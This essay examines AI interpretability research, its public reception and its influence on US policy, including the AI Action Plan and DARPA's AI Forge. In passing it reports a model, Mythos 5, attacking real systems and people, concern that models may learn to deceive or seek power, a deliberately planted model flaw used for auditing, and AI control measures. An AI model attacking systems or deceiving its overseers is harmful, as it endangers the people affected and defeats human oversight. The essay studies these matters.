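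More importantly, Salvaggio distinguishes interpretability from transparency. A company may be unable to explain what its model's neurons do, but it knows what training data it chose, how it judged that data, and what hidden instructions it adds to users' conversations. Salvaggio cites a hidden prompt that told Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to give "truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Someone who wondered why Grok took a contrarian tone could have learned a lot from that instruction without examining the model's activations.

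Alondra Nelson, a scholar of science and society, made a broader version of this argument in a 2026 talk, which *When the “Black Box Problem” Becomes the Default Message* summarizes. Nelson distinguished what is unknowable about AI from what companies could find out with enough effort, and from what they already know but keep to themselves, such as unpublished research, the results of attempts to make a model misbehave, and internal monitoring logs. Nelson argued that the industry seems to blur these lines on purpose, so that companies can say "it's a black box" in response to questions they could have answered with evidence.

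Readers can confuse what nobody knows with what a company withholds even if no one intends to mislead them, and intent is hard to prove. A reporter who writes that nobody knows how AI works has no particular reason to ask what the company does know. Even in the paper behind *Mapping the Mind*, Templeton and colleagues withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and the units on some plots, citing safety and competitive reasons. They said so openly, but these omissions have nothing to do with the difficulty of understanding neural networks.

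Some critics go further and reject the claim that AI systems are black boxes. In February 2026, The New Yorker's *What Is Claude?* described computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's view that it is "O.K." not to know what these systems are, and told readers that "we don't really understand how they work." Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* replied, "This is false."

The claim that researchers don't know how AI models work is false if "how they work" means the program, because engineers know its design and arithmetic. Researchers who say they don't understand a model usually mean that they can't explain how its learned parameters produce a particular behavior. Salvaggio accepts this, writing that Amodei's statement is accurate in the context of Anthropic's research.

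The rhyming experiment is good evidence for the researchers' claim. Anthropic had built Haiku and had its parameters and training data, so it already had everything a company could disclose. Its researchers were still surprised to find that the model planned its rhymes. Knowing that a model imitates its training text would not have told them whether it plans, since improvising a rhyme and planning one can produce the same couplet. It also would not have revealed the two parallel routes that Haiku uses for addition.

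A common reply is that we trust people even though they are black boxes too. Sam Altman, for example, has argued that we can ask people to explain their thinking without understanding their neurons. Kahn answered in Fortune that human errors tend to fall into familiar patterns, whereas a language model can fail in ways that a person almost never would. Salvaggio answered that people outside the industry don't know what rules the models are following. The term "black box" describes only computations that nobody has traced, but a strange answer may instead come from an instruction that the company wrote and hasn't published.

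## Have the demonstrations changed what the public believes?

Nobody knows, because no published study seems to have measured people's beliefs before and after they talked to Golden Gate Claude or read about circuit tracing. The available evidence comes from general polls about AI and from experiments in which people used interpretability tools or read other kinds of explanation. It gives only some idea of how a demonstration could affect someone's beliefs.

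A demonstration might teach people something true about how language models work. It might also make them trust a model or its developer more, or make them more likely to think the model has a mind. It can teach them without having these other effects. For example, a reader who learns that Haiku's explanation of its own arithmetic was wrong knows more about the model but has less reason to trust its explanations.

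The missing study would be fairly easy to run. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people about AI before and after they read a briefing that described an AI system in either anthropomorphic or non-anthropomorphic language. Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading, to test whether they picked up the briefing's language. Researchers could do the same with Anthropic's post about "thoughts," using an article on another subject as the control. But this would provide little evidence about people who only saw a headline, or about what anyone remembered a month later.

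### What the polls can and can't show

Many Americans believe chatbots work in ways that would leave interpretability research nothing to explain. A Searchlight Institute survey, reported in *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026), asked what a chatbot does when someone gives it a question. Only 28% correctly answered that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looked up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person wrote each reply. Regular AI users did no better, with 27% answering correctly.

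If a chatbot looked up its answers, it would be easy to explain where they came from. People who believe chatbots work this way probably haven't wondered how a model produces its answers, which is what a story about finding features inside a model helps explain. One survey can't show whether the demonstrations had helped a little, but most people had evidently not learned that chatbots don't look up their answers, the basic fact that makes the research necessary.

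People increasingly think they understand AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59% of respondents in August 2026 said they understood the basics of how it works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents also judged 12 statements about AI, and their answers showed a gap between how much they knew and how much they thought they knew.

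No major poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked whether people believe AI developers understand their own systems, although the demonstrations address this belief most directly. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) has the nearest figure: 24.5% of Americans considered generative AI systems transparent about how they produce their results. The rest might think that nobody understands the systems or that the companies do but won't explain them, or they might have no opinion.

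Any effect would probably be too small for a poll to detect. If 5% of adults read about a demonstration and one in ten of those readers changed their answer to a poll question as a result, the national figure would move by half a percentage point. The margin of error in a poll of 1,000 people is about three points.

Larger changes in opinion are more likely to have causes other than the demonstrations. Gallup (2026) found that Americans became less favorable toward AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes. Anthropic released prominent demonstrations in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so the demonstrations can't easily explain both the rise and the fall. Americans' personal experience of AI was also growing. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported that 51% had used AI tools to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025.

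Partisanship can also change opinion. Rutgers found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46% between late 2024 and August 2026, but fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. This reversal has no obvious connection to research on neural networks.

In a June 2026 CNN poll reported by Good Morning America, 69% of Americans trusted AI developers only a little or not at all to do what is best. Nobody knows what the figure would have been without the demonstrations.

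### Does looking inside a model teach people how it works?

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment with 61 people who had no formal background in AI. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a web tool that shows which words each layer's activations are closest to. Users can also drag an activation from one prompt into another. In one example, an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower makes the model place the Colosseum in Paris instead of Rome. This is much like Anthropic's swap of Texas for California, except that members of the public can do it themselves with their own prompts.

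The researchers randomly assigned 32 people to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the architecture of a language model. Afterward, the PatchLens group answered an average of 7.4 of 13 questions correctly, compared with 8.7 for the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.8 fewer correct answers for the PatchLens group to 0.3 more. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the scores don't show how much either group learned. But the result gives no reason to think altering a model's activations teaches the basics better than a good guide to its parts.

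The PatchLens group nevertheless rated their own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30. Their self-ratings exceeded their test scores on six of nine topics, compared with only one for the other group, though this comparison is rough because it converts a five-point rating into a percentage. The topics with the largest gaps included the difference between a model being confident and being correct, and the difference between producing an answer and retrieving one, which is what people get wrong when they think a model looks up its answers in a database.

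PatchLens got people to experiment. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 people using the other tool. PatchLens users also found the work less mentally demanding. One reused a form from the tutorial to ask, "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday," a question that can show users that the model has access only to the prompt. Golden Gate Claude may have encouraged the same kind of play, but its users had no tutorial. The PatchLens participants had also signed up for an hour-long study and said they were at least moderately interested in how these systems work, so they were probably easier to teach than the average newspaper reader.

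Even experts can steer a model without understanding how steering works. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) describes interviews with eight experts who used steering to correct mistakes by CLIP, a model that relates images to text. All eight succeeded, but only one understood that the control multiplied the strength of existing activations. Four thought it adjusted the model's parameters, and one thought it was fine-tuning. Anthropic had told the public that Golden Gate Claude was not fine-tuned, but probably few users came away with a clear idea of how steering differs from fine-tuning.

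Trying steering led the experts to base their trust in an explanation less on whether it sounded plausible and more on how the model responded when they changed something. This is a better reason to trust an explanation, but a chatbot altered in advance can't fully provide it because users don't make the changes themselves.

### Trust in the model

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested in *Neural Transparency* whether seeing a model's internals makes people trust it more. They asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Before the conversation, 42 of them saw a colorful chart predicting, from the model's activations, how empathetic, honest or sycophantic the chatbot would be. The others saw only definitions of the traits.

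People who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7 after chatting, compared with 5.13 for the others. Karny and colleagues concluded that the chart had increased trust, but the evidence is weak. The chart group had been somewhat more trusting before they saw it, though not significantly, and the change in trust during the study did not differ significantly between the groups. The final trust rating was also the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach statistical significance (p = 0.042). If the chart had no effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time.

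It is much clearer that people liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05. Yet they revised their instructions no more often than the control group, ended up with similar chatbots, and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behavior. A company that judged such a tool by user ratings would therefore overestimate its effect.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes an older and much larger set of experiments, which tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice its mistakes. In these experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom in a New York apartment.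 The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they had learned something about it. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact black box, even though following them would have improved their estimates. The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's price for it was much too high. People who could see the formula followed this bad prediction more closely than people who couldn't. This happened in both experiments, the first with 1,250 people and the second with 750.

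The researchers think the formula distracted people from the strange apartment rather than making them trust the model too much. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who later saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than before. In the fourth, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared when the researchers pointed out which apartments were unusual. The two-term formula explained the model completely, which no demonstration on Claude has come close to doing, yet it did not help people tell when the model was wrong.

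People may also be satisfied with explanations that contain no information. In a 1978 study, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to cut in line at a photocopier. For small requests, adding "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as giving a real reason. Malin Eiband and colleagues later found that empty explanations from a food recommendation program produced about as much trust as real ones, although only 30 people took part. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) draws on research of this kind to warn that people can trust meaningless explanations and rely too much on interpretability aids.

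An explanation can do more harm when it supports a false claim. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that such systems can also amplify belief in misinformation. The paper concerns explanations that a system gives for its claims, not evidence from its activations, so the finding applies more directly to a chatbot's account of itself than to Anthropic's account of a chatbot.

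Explanations can raise or lower people's trust in a model. Lincroft and colleagues cite studies of language models in which explanations helped people trust the right answers and others in which they inflated trust. They also cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru, who gave people a short lesson on a model's mechanism and limitations. The lesson didn't stop them from accepting the model's wrong recommendations, and it led them to ignore more of the right ones. Clerc and colleagues found that a two-hour workshop did improve people's accuracy in judging a chatbot's responses, though a news story can't provide nearly that much teaching.

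### The appeal of irrelevant neuroscience

Psychologists have studied a similar problem for nearly two decades. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings. The bad ones merely restated the finding. Some versions of each also included a logically irrelevant remark about the brain. For example, one finding is that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. A bad explanation is that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, and the researchers could add that brain scans link this to circuits in the frontal lobe.

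Weisberg's participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations, but the novices and students found the bad ones more satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience. The experts did not, and they thought the neuroscience made the good explanations worse.

This finding has held up fairly well. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) combined five new replications with the original result and estimated that neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) found in an online study of 430 people that neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. But when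 the researchers tried one of Weisberg's examples on 887 biology and biochemistry students over the years, the students rated the good explanation highest when it came without neuroscience.

A related claim about pictures has replicated much less well. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that people found articles about brain research more convincing when an image of a brain accompanied them. Michael and colleagues repeated McCabe and Castel's most successful experiment ten times, with 1,971 people in total. When the new and original data were combined, the image raised agreement by only 0.07 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.26 in the original. The image may have added little because the article already discussed brain scans.

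If people respond to explanations of AI in the same way, a sentence about a model's features would persuade readers more than a colorful attribution graph would. There is some reason to expect this, since Väth and colleagues cite research in which people favored explanations that referred to smaller parts or more basic processes in several sciences, not only psychology. Interpretability research offers that kind of explanation, and most of its public audience has little expertise.

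Feature names could be especially appealing as explanations. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes that people prefer explanations that include a label for the phenomenon, even an empty one. "Claude talked about the bridge because its bridge feature was active" sounds like an explanation, but without the clamping experiment it would be close to restating that Claude talked about the bridge.

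The comparison is limited because Weisberg and colleagues added neuroscience they knew was irrelevant, whereas the evidence in Anthropic's demonstrations, such as the swap of Texas for California, often bears directly on the claim. Still, the psychology experiments suggest that readers may struggle to distinguish such evidence from irrelevant detail.

The experiments also measured how satisfying people found an explanation, which is narrower than trust in AI. A reader could be satisfied with Anthropic's explanation of why Claude makes up a calculation and trust Claude less because of it. In a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, the effect of neuroscience was mild overall, but larger when people rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when they said how convinced they were.

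People's existing beliefs also affect how they judge research. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, had people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Readers considered the study sound when its result agreed with their beliefs and rated it poorly when it didn't. People who think the companies have AI under control and people who think nobody does could both find support in the same story about a small advance in interpretability.

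Nobody seems to have tried Weisberg's design on explanations of AI. Researchers could write good and circular explanations of a chatbot's answer, then add an irrelevant sentence about the model's internal features to half of them. This would measure how much interpretability language persuades people by itself.

### Do people come to see a mind?

Before circuit tracing reached the news, many people were already willing to consider that a chatbot might be conscious. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming, in which most participants gave at least some probability to ChatGPT having conscious experience. More frequent users gave higher estimates. This doesn't show that use causes the belief, since people who see a mind in ChatGPT may enjoy talking to it more. But so many people are starting to use AI that any national increase in the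 belief would be hard to attribute to a few demonstrations.

People can see some kind of mind in a chatbot and still have a low opinion of its judgment. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, only 28.9% of Americans thought generative AI systems could operate in the public's best interest.

The press often describes what happens inside models as thinking, but people may talk this way anyway. The research center CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* describes interviews with people in the United States and India who lacked a clear vocabulary for how chatbots work and used words such as "thinking" and "reading" instead. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) reports something similar about self-driving cars. Such language is only weak evidence that people believe these systems have minds, because few people who say that a car wants to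 turn left believe it has desires.

A demonstration could make people more or less inclined to believe that a chatbot is conscious or has feelings. Kang and colleagues found that people saw more consciousness in a model when it reflected on its own thinking or expressed its own emotions. Some of Anthropic's results could have the same effect, such as the J-lens showing the words "thoughts" and "consciousness" while Claude counted to five. But Golden Gate Claude's love for the bridge began when engineers turned up one feature and ended when they took the demo down. Someone who saw that might find other feelings a chatbot expresses less convincing.

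*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that understanding how a system works is far from guaranteed to stop people treating it as a mind, and cites earlier research in which people responded socially to computers that they knew were machines. So a demonstration could fully teach people how a system works without changing their belief that it has a mind.

People's beliefs about AI minds can also change when the model hasn't. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* proposes showing people the same model through four different interfaces. If their estimates of its consciousness differed sharply, the cause would have to be how people make these judgments. The same test would work for a demonstration. One group could read that Claude "thinks of" the word "rabbit" before it writes the line, and another could read that a pattern linked to "rabbit" is active before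 it writes the line. Both groups would have read about the same experiment, so any gap between their answers would be due to the wording.

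## What influence have they had on government policy?

In July 2025 the White House recommended a federal research program on interpretability. In June 2026 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, announced such a program, AI Forge. Both came after Anthropic's best-known demonstrations, and some people who advise the government have used them in their arguments. But the officials behind the recommendation and the program publicly gave other reasons, and federal advisers had called for similar research before the first demonstration.

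### What would count as influence?

Four kinds of evidence could connect a demonstration to a policy. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- Timing: the policy came after the demonstration. By mid-2025 this was true of nearly every new AI policy, so it shows very little.
- Wording: the policy repeats a distinctive phrase or argument from the demonstration. This is better evidence, unless both took it from somewhere else.
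- Citation: the policy text refers to the result. Its authors must have known about the result, though they may have added the reference to support a decision they had already made.
- Testimony: an official who took part in the decision says that the result changed it.

Officials' testimony can be wrong too, since they forget things and have reasons to be polite to companies. It also can't fully establish what the government would have done if Golden Gate Claude had never been released. Influence on think tanks is easier to document because they usually name their sources.

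### The AI Action Plan

The White House released America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. Its passage on interpretability, as archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), consists of one paragraph and three recommendations. The White House wrote that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood." It argued that because experts often can't explain a particular output, they have trouble predicting what a model will do, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake.

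The White House mainly recommended that DARPA lead a technology program on interpretability, AI control (keeping AI systems under human control) and adversarial robustness (making them withstand deliberate attacks). DARPA's partners would be the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing AI models. The White House also wanted the next national plan for AI research to prioritize all three subjects. It proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws, among other things.

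These were only recommendations. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* noted on the day the plan was released that it isn't an executive order. The passage doesn't require AI companies to study their models' internals or to disclose what they find.

The plan came 14 months after Golden Gate Claude and four months after the circuit-tracing papers, so either could have influenced it. But the passage has no footnotes and doesn't name a company, a researcher or a result, so it doesn't show whether they did.

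The wording is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* had said it's "not clear why the model gave that particular response instead of another." The White House wrote that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output." The two statements are close in meaning, but this is the standard way to describe the problem, and by the summer of 2025 it was easy to find elsewhere. VandeHei and Allen had made the same point in Axios a few weeks earlier. The White House passage doesn't mention features, circuits or a microscope, which would have been much better evidence of influence.

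If the plan's drafters knew of the demonstrations, the admission that accompanied them seems to have influenced the drafters more than the findings did. The passage leaves out the progress that Anthropic reported alongside that admission. The drafters evidently did not share the view of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had told governments the black box problem was solved.

### What Amodei asked for

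Dario Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published three months before the plan, is the most prominent attempt to base an argument about policy on the demonstrations. Amodei argued that many of the risks of AI come from its opacity. Researchers can't rule out that a model has learned to deceive people, because they can't catch it thinking deceitfully and can't trust its answer if they ask. Companies can discover a jailbreak only by trying it. Opacity also legally prevents some uses of AI, such as in mortgage lending, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions.

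Amodei described the field's progress as the beginning of a solution, using Golden Gate Claude and the question about Dallas as examples. He also described an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. The goal was an "MRI for AI," a checkup that could reliably find problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Amodei was willing to bet strongly that this would exist within five to ten years, but he saw the work as urgent because he thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

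He asked governments for less than his argument might suggest. He wanted them to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed requiring the tests themselves at that stage, because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. This caution has held up fairly well. In September 2026, Anthropic's own tools gave inconclusive evidence about what Mythos 5 had believed when it attacked real systems, so a law requiring interpretability tests to find no problems would have been very hard to enforce.

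He also asked for controls on chip exports to China, a policy he had long supported for other reasons. He argued that democracies with a lead of one or two years could spend part of it making interpretability work before they built the most powerful systems.

Amodei, the best-known advocate of interpretability, directed his appeal for more research to companies, academics and independent researchers. He didn't ask for a government research program, which is the Action Plan's main interpretability recommendation.

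### The Federation of American Scientists memo

A closer match is a policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. It carries no date, but the author discussed the Trump administration's AI agenda at length without mentioning the Action Plan, which suggests that the memo came first. This table compares the two sets of requests with what the White House recommended:

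| Proposal | Amodei | Federation of American Scientists | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal money for interpretability research | Not requested | Yes, through agencies including DARPA and NSF | A program led by DARPA, with NSF and CAISI |
| Priority in the national AI research plan | Not requested | Yes | Yes |
| Joint work on security flaws | Not requested | Agreements between agencies, companies and researchers | A hackathon for academics |
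| Disclosure of how companies use interpretability | Yes | Possibly helpful, but not enough | Not in the interpretability passage |
| Preference for interpretable AI in government purchases | Not requested | Yes | Not in the interpretability passage |
| Chip export controls | Yes | Not requested | Yes |

The memo and the plan name the same agencies, research and planning document, and both include the argument that interpretability would let the government use AI in high-stakes work with more confidence. These similarities are the best circumstantial evidence that any outside document influenced the passage, but they aren't very strong evidence, because DARPA and NSF are obvious choices for anyone who wants the government to fund risky computer science. The author also cited other people who were calling for more work on interpretability at the time, so the White House could have got the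 idea from several places.

The memo's references suggest that its author, writing for policymakers, found a long technical paper less useful than a chief executive's explanation of why the research mattered. The memo cites *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* once, in a list of six papers showing that companies had "reached new research milestones," and doesn't describe any of its experiments. It cites Amodei's essay six times, for the comparison with an MRI, the difficulty of finding jailbreaks and the idea of mandatory disclosure, among other points.

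Amodei's personal bet was that reliable diagnosis would arrive within five to ten years. The memo presented this as a projection by "AI companies" of how long it could take to understand models' internals reliably, which makes one executive's optimistic estimate sound like an industry consensus.

The author also had direct help from researchers. The acknowledgments include Lee Sharkey, lead author on the 2025 review of open problems in the field. Someone like Sharkey could have explained the research well to the author without any public demonstration, and may have been more frank about the difficulties. The memo does mention that interpretability has attracted skepticism and that a good safety strategy also needs other methods.

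### Two think tanks after the plan

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, used Anthropic's publicity to criticize the plan for doing too little. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published five days after the plan, quoted the paragraph from *Mapping the Mind* in which Anthropic compared AI models to a black box and asked how anyone could trust them. It called the proposed DARPA partnership a start but said it lacked "the urgency and scale this issue demands," and called for a dedicated national effort instead.

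The article doesn't mention the bridge, or that Anthropic wrote that paragraph to introduce its discovery of millions of features. The article is fair to Anthropic, which did say those things and presumably still believed them, but a reader would learn only that an AI company admitted it didn't understand its models.

On August 20, 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *A Guide to AI Interpretability*, a primer for policymakers that retells the Golden Gate Bridge experiment. This is a clear case of a demonstration reaching a policy audience. The retelling is mostly accurate, and the author understood that the intervention tested whether the feature could cause the behavior.

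The primer describes the bridge as "an outlier" and most concepts as much messier. As a contrast, it gives a feature that researchers had labeled "starts with the letter S," which was active on words such as "stream," "store" and "stair" but very often not on "short." A policymaker who read this would get a more sober view of the method than most newspaper coverage had offered.

The primer also divides the field into mechanistic interpretability, which it calls "precise but impractical," and a looser approach that looks for broad patterns such as honesty or sarcasm, which it calls "practical but imprecise." The author doubted that either would ever explain a model completely, and recommended public funding for both. The author also proposed more technical experts in government, a standard format for companies to report what they know about their models' internals, and perhaps tax credits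 or purchasing preferences for models that companies could show they understood.

The primer and the AEI article came out too late to influence the Action Plan. They could have influenced AI Forge, which DARPA was still designing. The primer recommended funding research through the three agencies that went on to run AI Forge, but the White House had named those agencies before the primer came out.

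### AI Forge

DARPA announced the program on June 1 in *AI Forge* (2026). It developed the program with NSF, in close collaboration with CAISI. The program pays university teams to work on problems that matter to national security but don't offer AI companies a quick profit. The companies are supposed to contribute expertise and access to computing power and models.

The research agenda is in a separate document, DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for universities that want to apply. It sets out 15 research challenges, five each for interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA based them partly on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies, which it didn't name, and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. It also drew on the Action Plan and conversations with the people who wrote it.

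Two of the five interpretability challenges clearly involve examining a model's internal workings. In one, DARPA complained that many current methods provide only correlations. It wanted to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they would behave under stress, so that operators could accurately predict what a system would do. Golden Gate Claude showed that a feature could cause a behavior, but nobody could have used it to predict how the model would respond to an emergency. The other challenge concerns agents, AI systems that plan and carry out long series of actions. DARPA wanted researchers to reconstruct an agent's internal state and explain why it took a whole sequence of actions, whereas an attribution graph explains one token.

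A third challenge is to produce automatic explanations that suit different users and keep working as models grow. DARPA warned that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much. This worry is sensible because many people are satisfied by empty explanations.

Many researchers would not count the other two as interpretability. One is about finding the cause of a failure after a long series of interactions "without access to model internals," and the other is about checking the work of AI systems that do science. DARPA defines interpretability broadly, as making the behavior, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to people, so a team could receive interpretability funding without looking at a model's activations.

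Government agencies often can't see inside the models they use or test, because companies keep the parameters private. When the UK AI Security Institute investigated Mythos 5's attacks on real people and organizations, it worked from the model's actions, answers and written reasoning. DARPA's black-box challenge is aimed at almost exactly this situation.

None of the 15 challenges cites a public demonstration. The closest reference is in the part about control, where DARPA lists "activation steering" as one possible way to correct an agent while it is running, along with overriding its prompt and taking away its tools. Golden Gate Claude is the most famous example of steering, so someone at DARPA may well have had it in mind. But the term covers many methods, including simpler ones that did better than features in AxBench, and isn't specific to Anthropic.

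The program manager, Matthew Marge, explained the case for AI Forge in a talk in August 2026. According to his slides, *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), commercial AI is built for speed and usefulness, but national security needs "verifiable trust under fire," and the market won't close the gap unaided. The slides include several Claude models as examples of how fast AI is advancing, but no interpretability research.

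### How much money is involved?

DARPA gave no total budget in its announcement. *AI Forge Program* (2026), its request for information from universities, described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year, and said DARPA expected to fund several annually. The limit for the first round was $1.5 million per project, according to *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, which runs the program's website. The limit covers labor and overhead but not computing. If DARPA funded six projects at the limit, and a third of them were about interpretability, interpretability would receive $3 million. That would be useful to a university laboratory but far smaller than the national effort AEI wanted.

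Universities have shown strong interest. In August 2026, the AI Forge site listed 129 participating institutions, along with government sponsors including the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and Cyber Command. A nonprofit, Riverside Research, handles the applications and contracts. AI Forge had no active projects at that point, so it had not yet produced any interpretability research.

Successful teams are expected to release their work under permissive open-source licenses, which would let outsiders check and reuse it. It's less clear how much access the teams will have to the internals of the companies' models. In the first round, they could ask for cloud computing and credits for using models. Credits normally pay for sending prompts and receiving answers, so a team that wanted activations from Claude would need further access from Anthropic. Without it, the team would have to work on open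 models, as outsiders already do.

Interpretability became a smaller part of the program in the second round. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges, two of them about interpretability, compared with five of 15 in the first round. Part of the drop is due to reclassification, since the challenge on AI scientists moved to a new category, AI assurance. The two remaining interpretability challenges are to predict emerging failures and to establish what caused them. DARPA seems to value explanations mainly as a way to prevent and investigate failures, so a method that did this without describing features or circuits would presumably suit it just as well.

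### Would it have happened anyway?

The Action Plan would quite possibly have supported interpretability research even without the demonstrations. The best evidence is that the federal government's own advisers had recommended such research before any of them took place. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, both the 2019 national plan for AI research and the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on AI called for more federal spending on making AI interpretable. The commission also warned that if AI systems were unpredictable, leaders wouldn't adopt them and operators wouldn't use them. The Action Plan contains almost the same argument four years later.

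DARPA had been funding work on explainable AI for years. It reported in *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* that it had invested more than $2 billion in AI since 2018 through its AI Next campaign, and it listed explanation among the techniques its programs were exploring. Only part of that money can have gone to explanation, but with this history DARPA didn't need Anthropic to tell it that opaque AI was a problem for the military.

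The demonstrations may still have had some influence, because the older recommendations weren't necessarily about the same thing. People have long used "interpretable" and "explainable" for any method that helps a user make sense of a model's decision, and little of that work involved looking for concepts inside a large language model. The demonstrations could have changed what officials thought was possible without changing what they wanted. But DARPA's broad definition suggests that the program still uses the older meaning.

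Direct contact with companies is another plausible explanation. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the work on the Action Plan and took account of more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. The White House had announced that number by the end of April 2025, the month of Amodei's essay, so few of the comments can have drawn on the essay. Some could have mentioned Golden Gate Claude, and a search of the comments would at least show whether anyone had raised the demonstration with the plan's authors.

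The companies' role in AI Forge is better documented, since eight of them helped choose its challenges. If Anthropic was one of them, its staff could have explained their research to officials in person. That would be influence by the company, and perhaps by the research, but it would have little to do with the public demonstrations.

Visible failures probably mattered too. In its report on the plan, Breaking Defense connected the DARPA proposal to language models' tendency to produce falsehoods unpredictably, and mentioned a Marine Corps manual that warned about the technology. An officer who has seen a chatbot invent a fact can recognize the problem without reading interpretability research. But failures don't by themselves show that interpretability is the answer. The government could instead test models more thoroughly, which the White House also recommended in the next part of the plan.

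Congress has shown more interest in testing than in interpretability. The House Science Committee noted that the plan's proposals on evaluating AI matched a bill it had passed in 2024 to authorize a center for that purpose. It summarized the interpretability proposal in the same paragraph without connecting it to any bill.

The White House treated interpretability, control and robustness as a package, which also counts against the demonstrations having had much influence. If Golden Gate Claude and the coverage of circuit tracing had been decisive, interpretability might have received its own program, or at least more attention than the other two. AI control got the same recommendation without any public demonstration nearly as popular, and it has three challenges in the second round of AI Forge, compared with two for interpretability.

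The demonstrations could have made the research look worth funding. Amodei wrote that for decades most people had assumed neural networks were impossible to understand, and an official who believed that would have had little reason to fund the work. By 2026 DARPA was asking how to "scale and operationalize recent advances in causal interpretability," so the program's designers clearly thought the field was making progress. But they attributed the advances to "promising academic research," and judging by their wording, they had probably been reading the technical papers. The research could have persuaded them even if Anthropic had never released Golden Gate Claude.

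## Who told governments that the black box problem was solved?

By early 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the White House, the US Senate and the House of Lords that recent advances had solved the black box problem. Interpretability researchers replied that this was false, and two of the claim's signatories later agreed. Some critics have partly blamed publicity from Anthropic, though there is little evidence for this.

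### Three documents, one paragraph

Andreessen Horowitz posted a letter to President Biden on X in early November 2023, a few days after he signed an executive order on AI. More than a dozen people signed the letter, including the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. They acknowledged that supporters of AI safety rules often bring up the "black box" nature of AI models, but wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue." *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes this wording. Yudkowsky and Soares believe advanced AI could kill everyone, so they are not neutral about a firm that campaigns against AI regulation.

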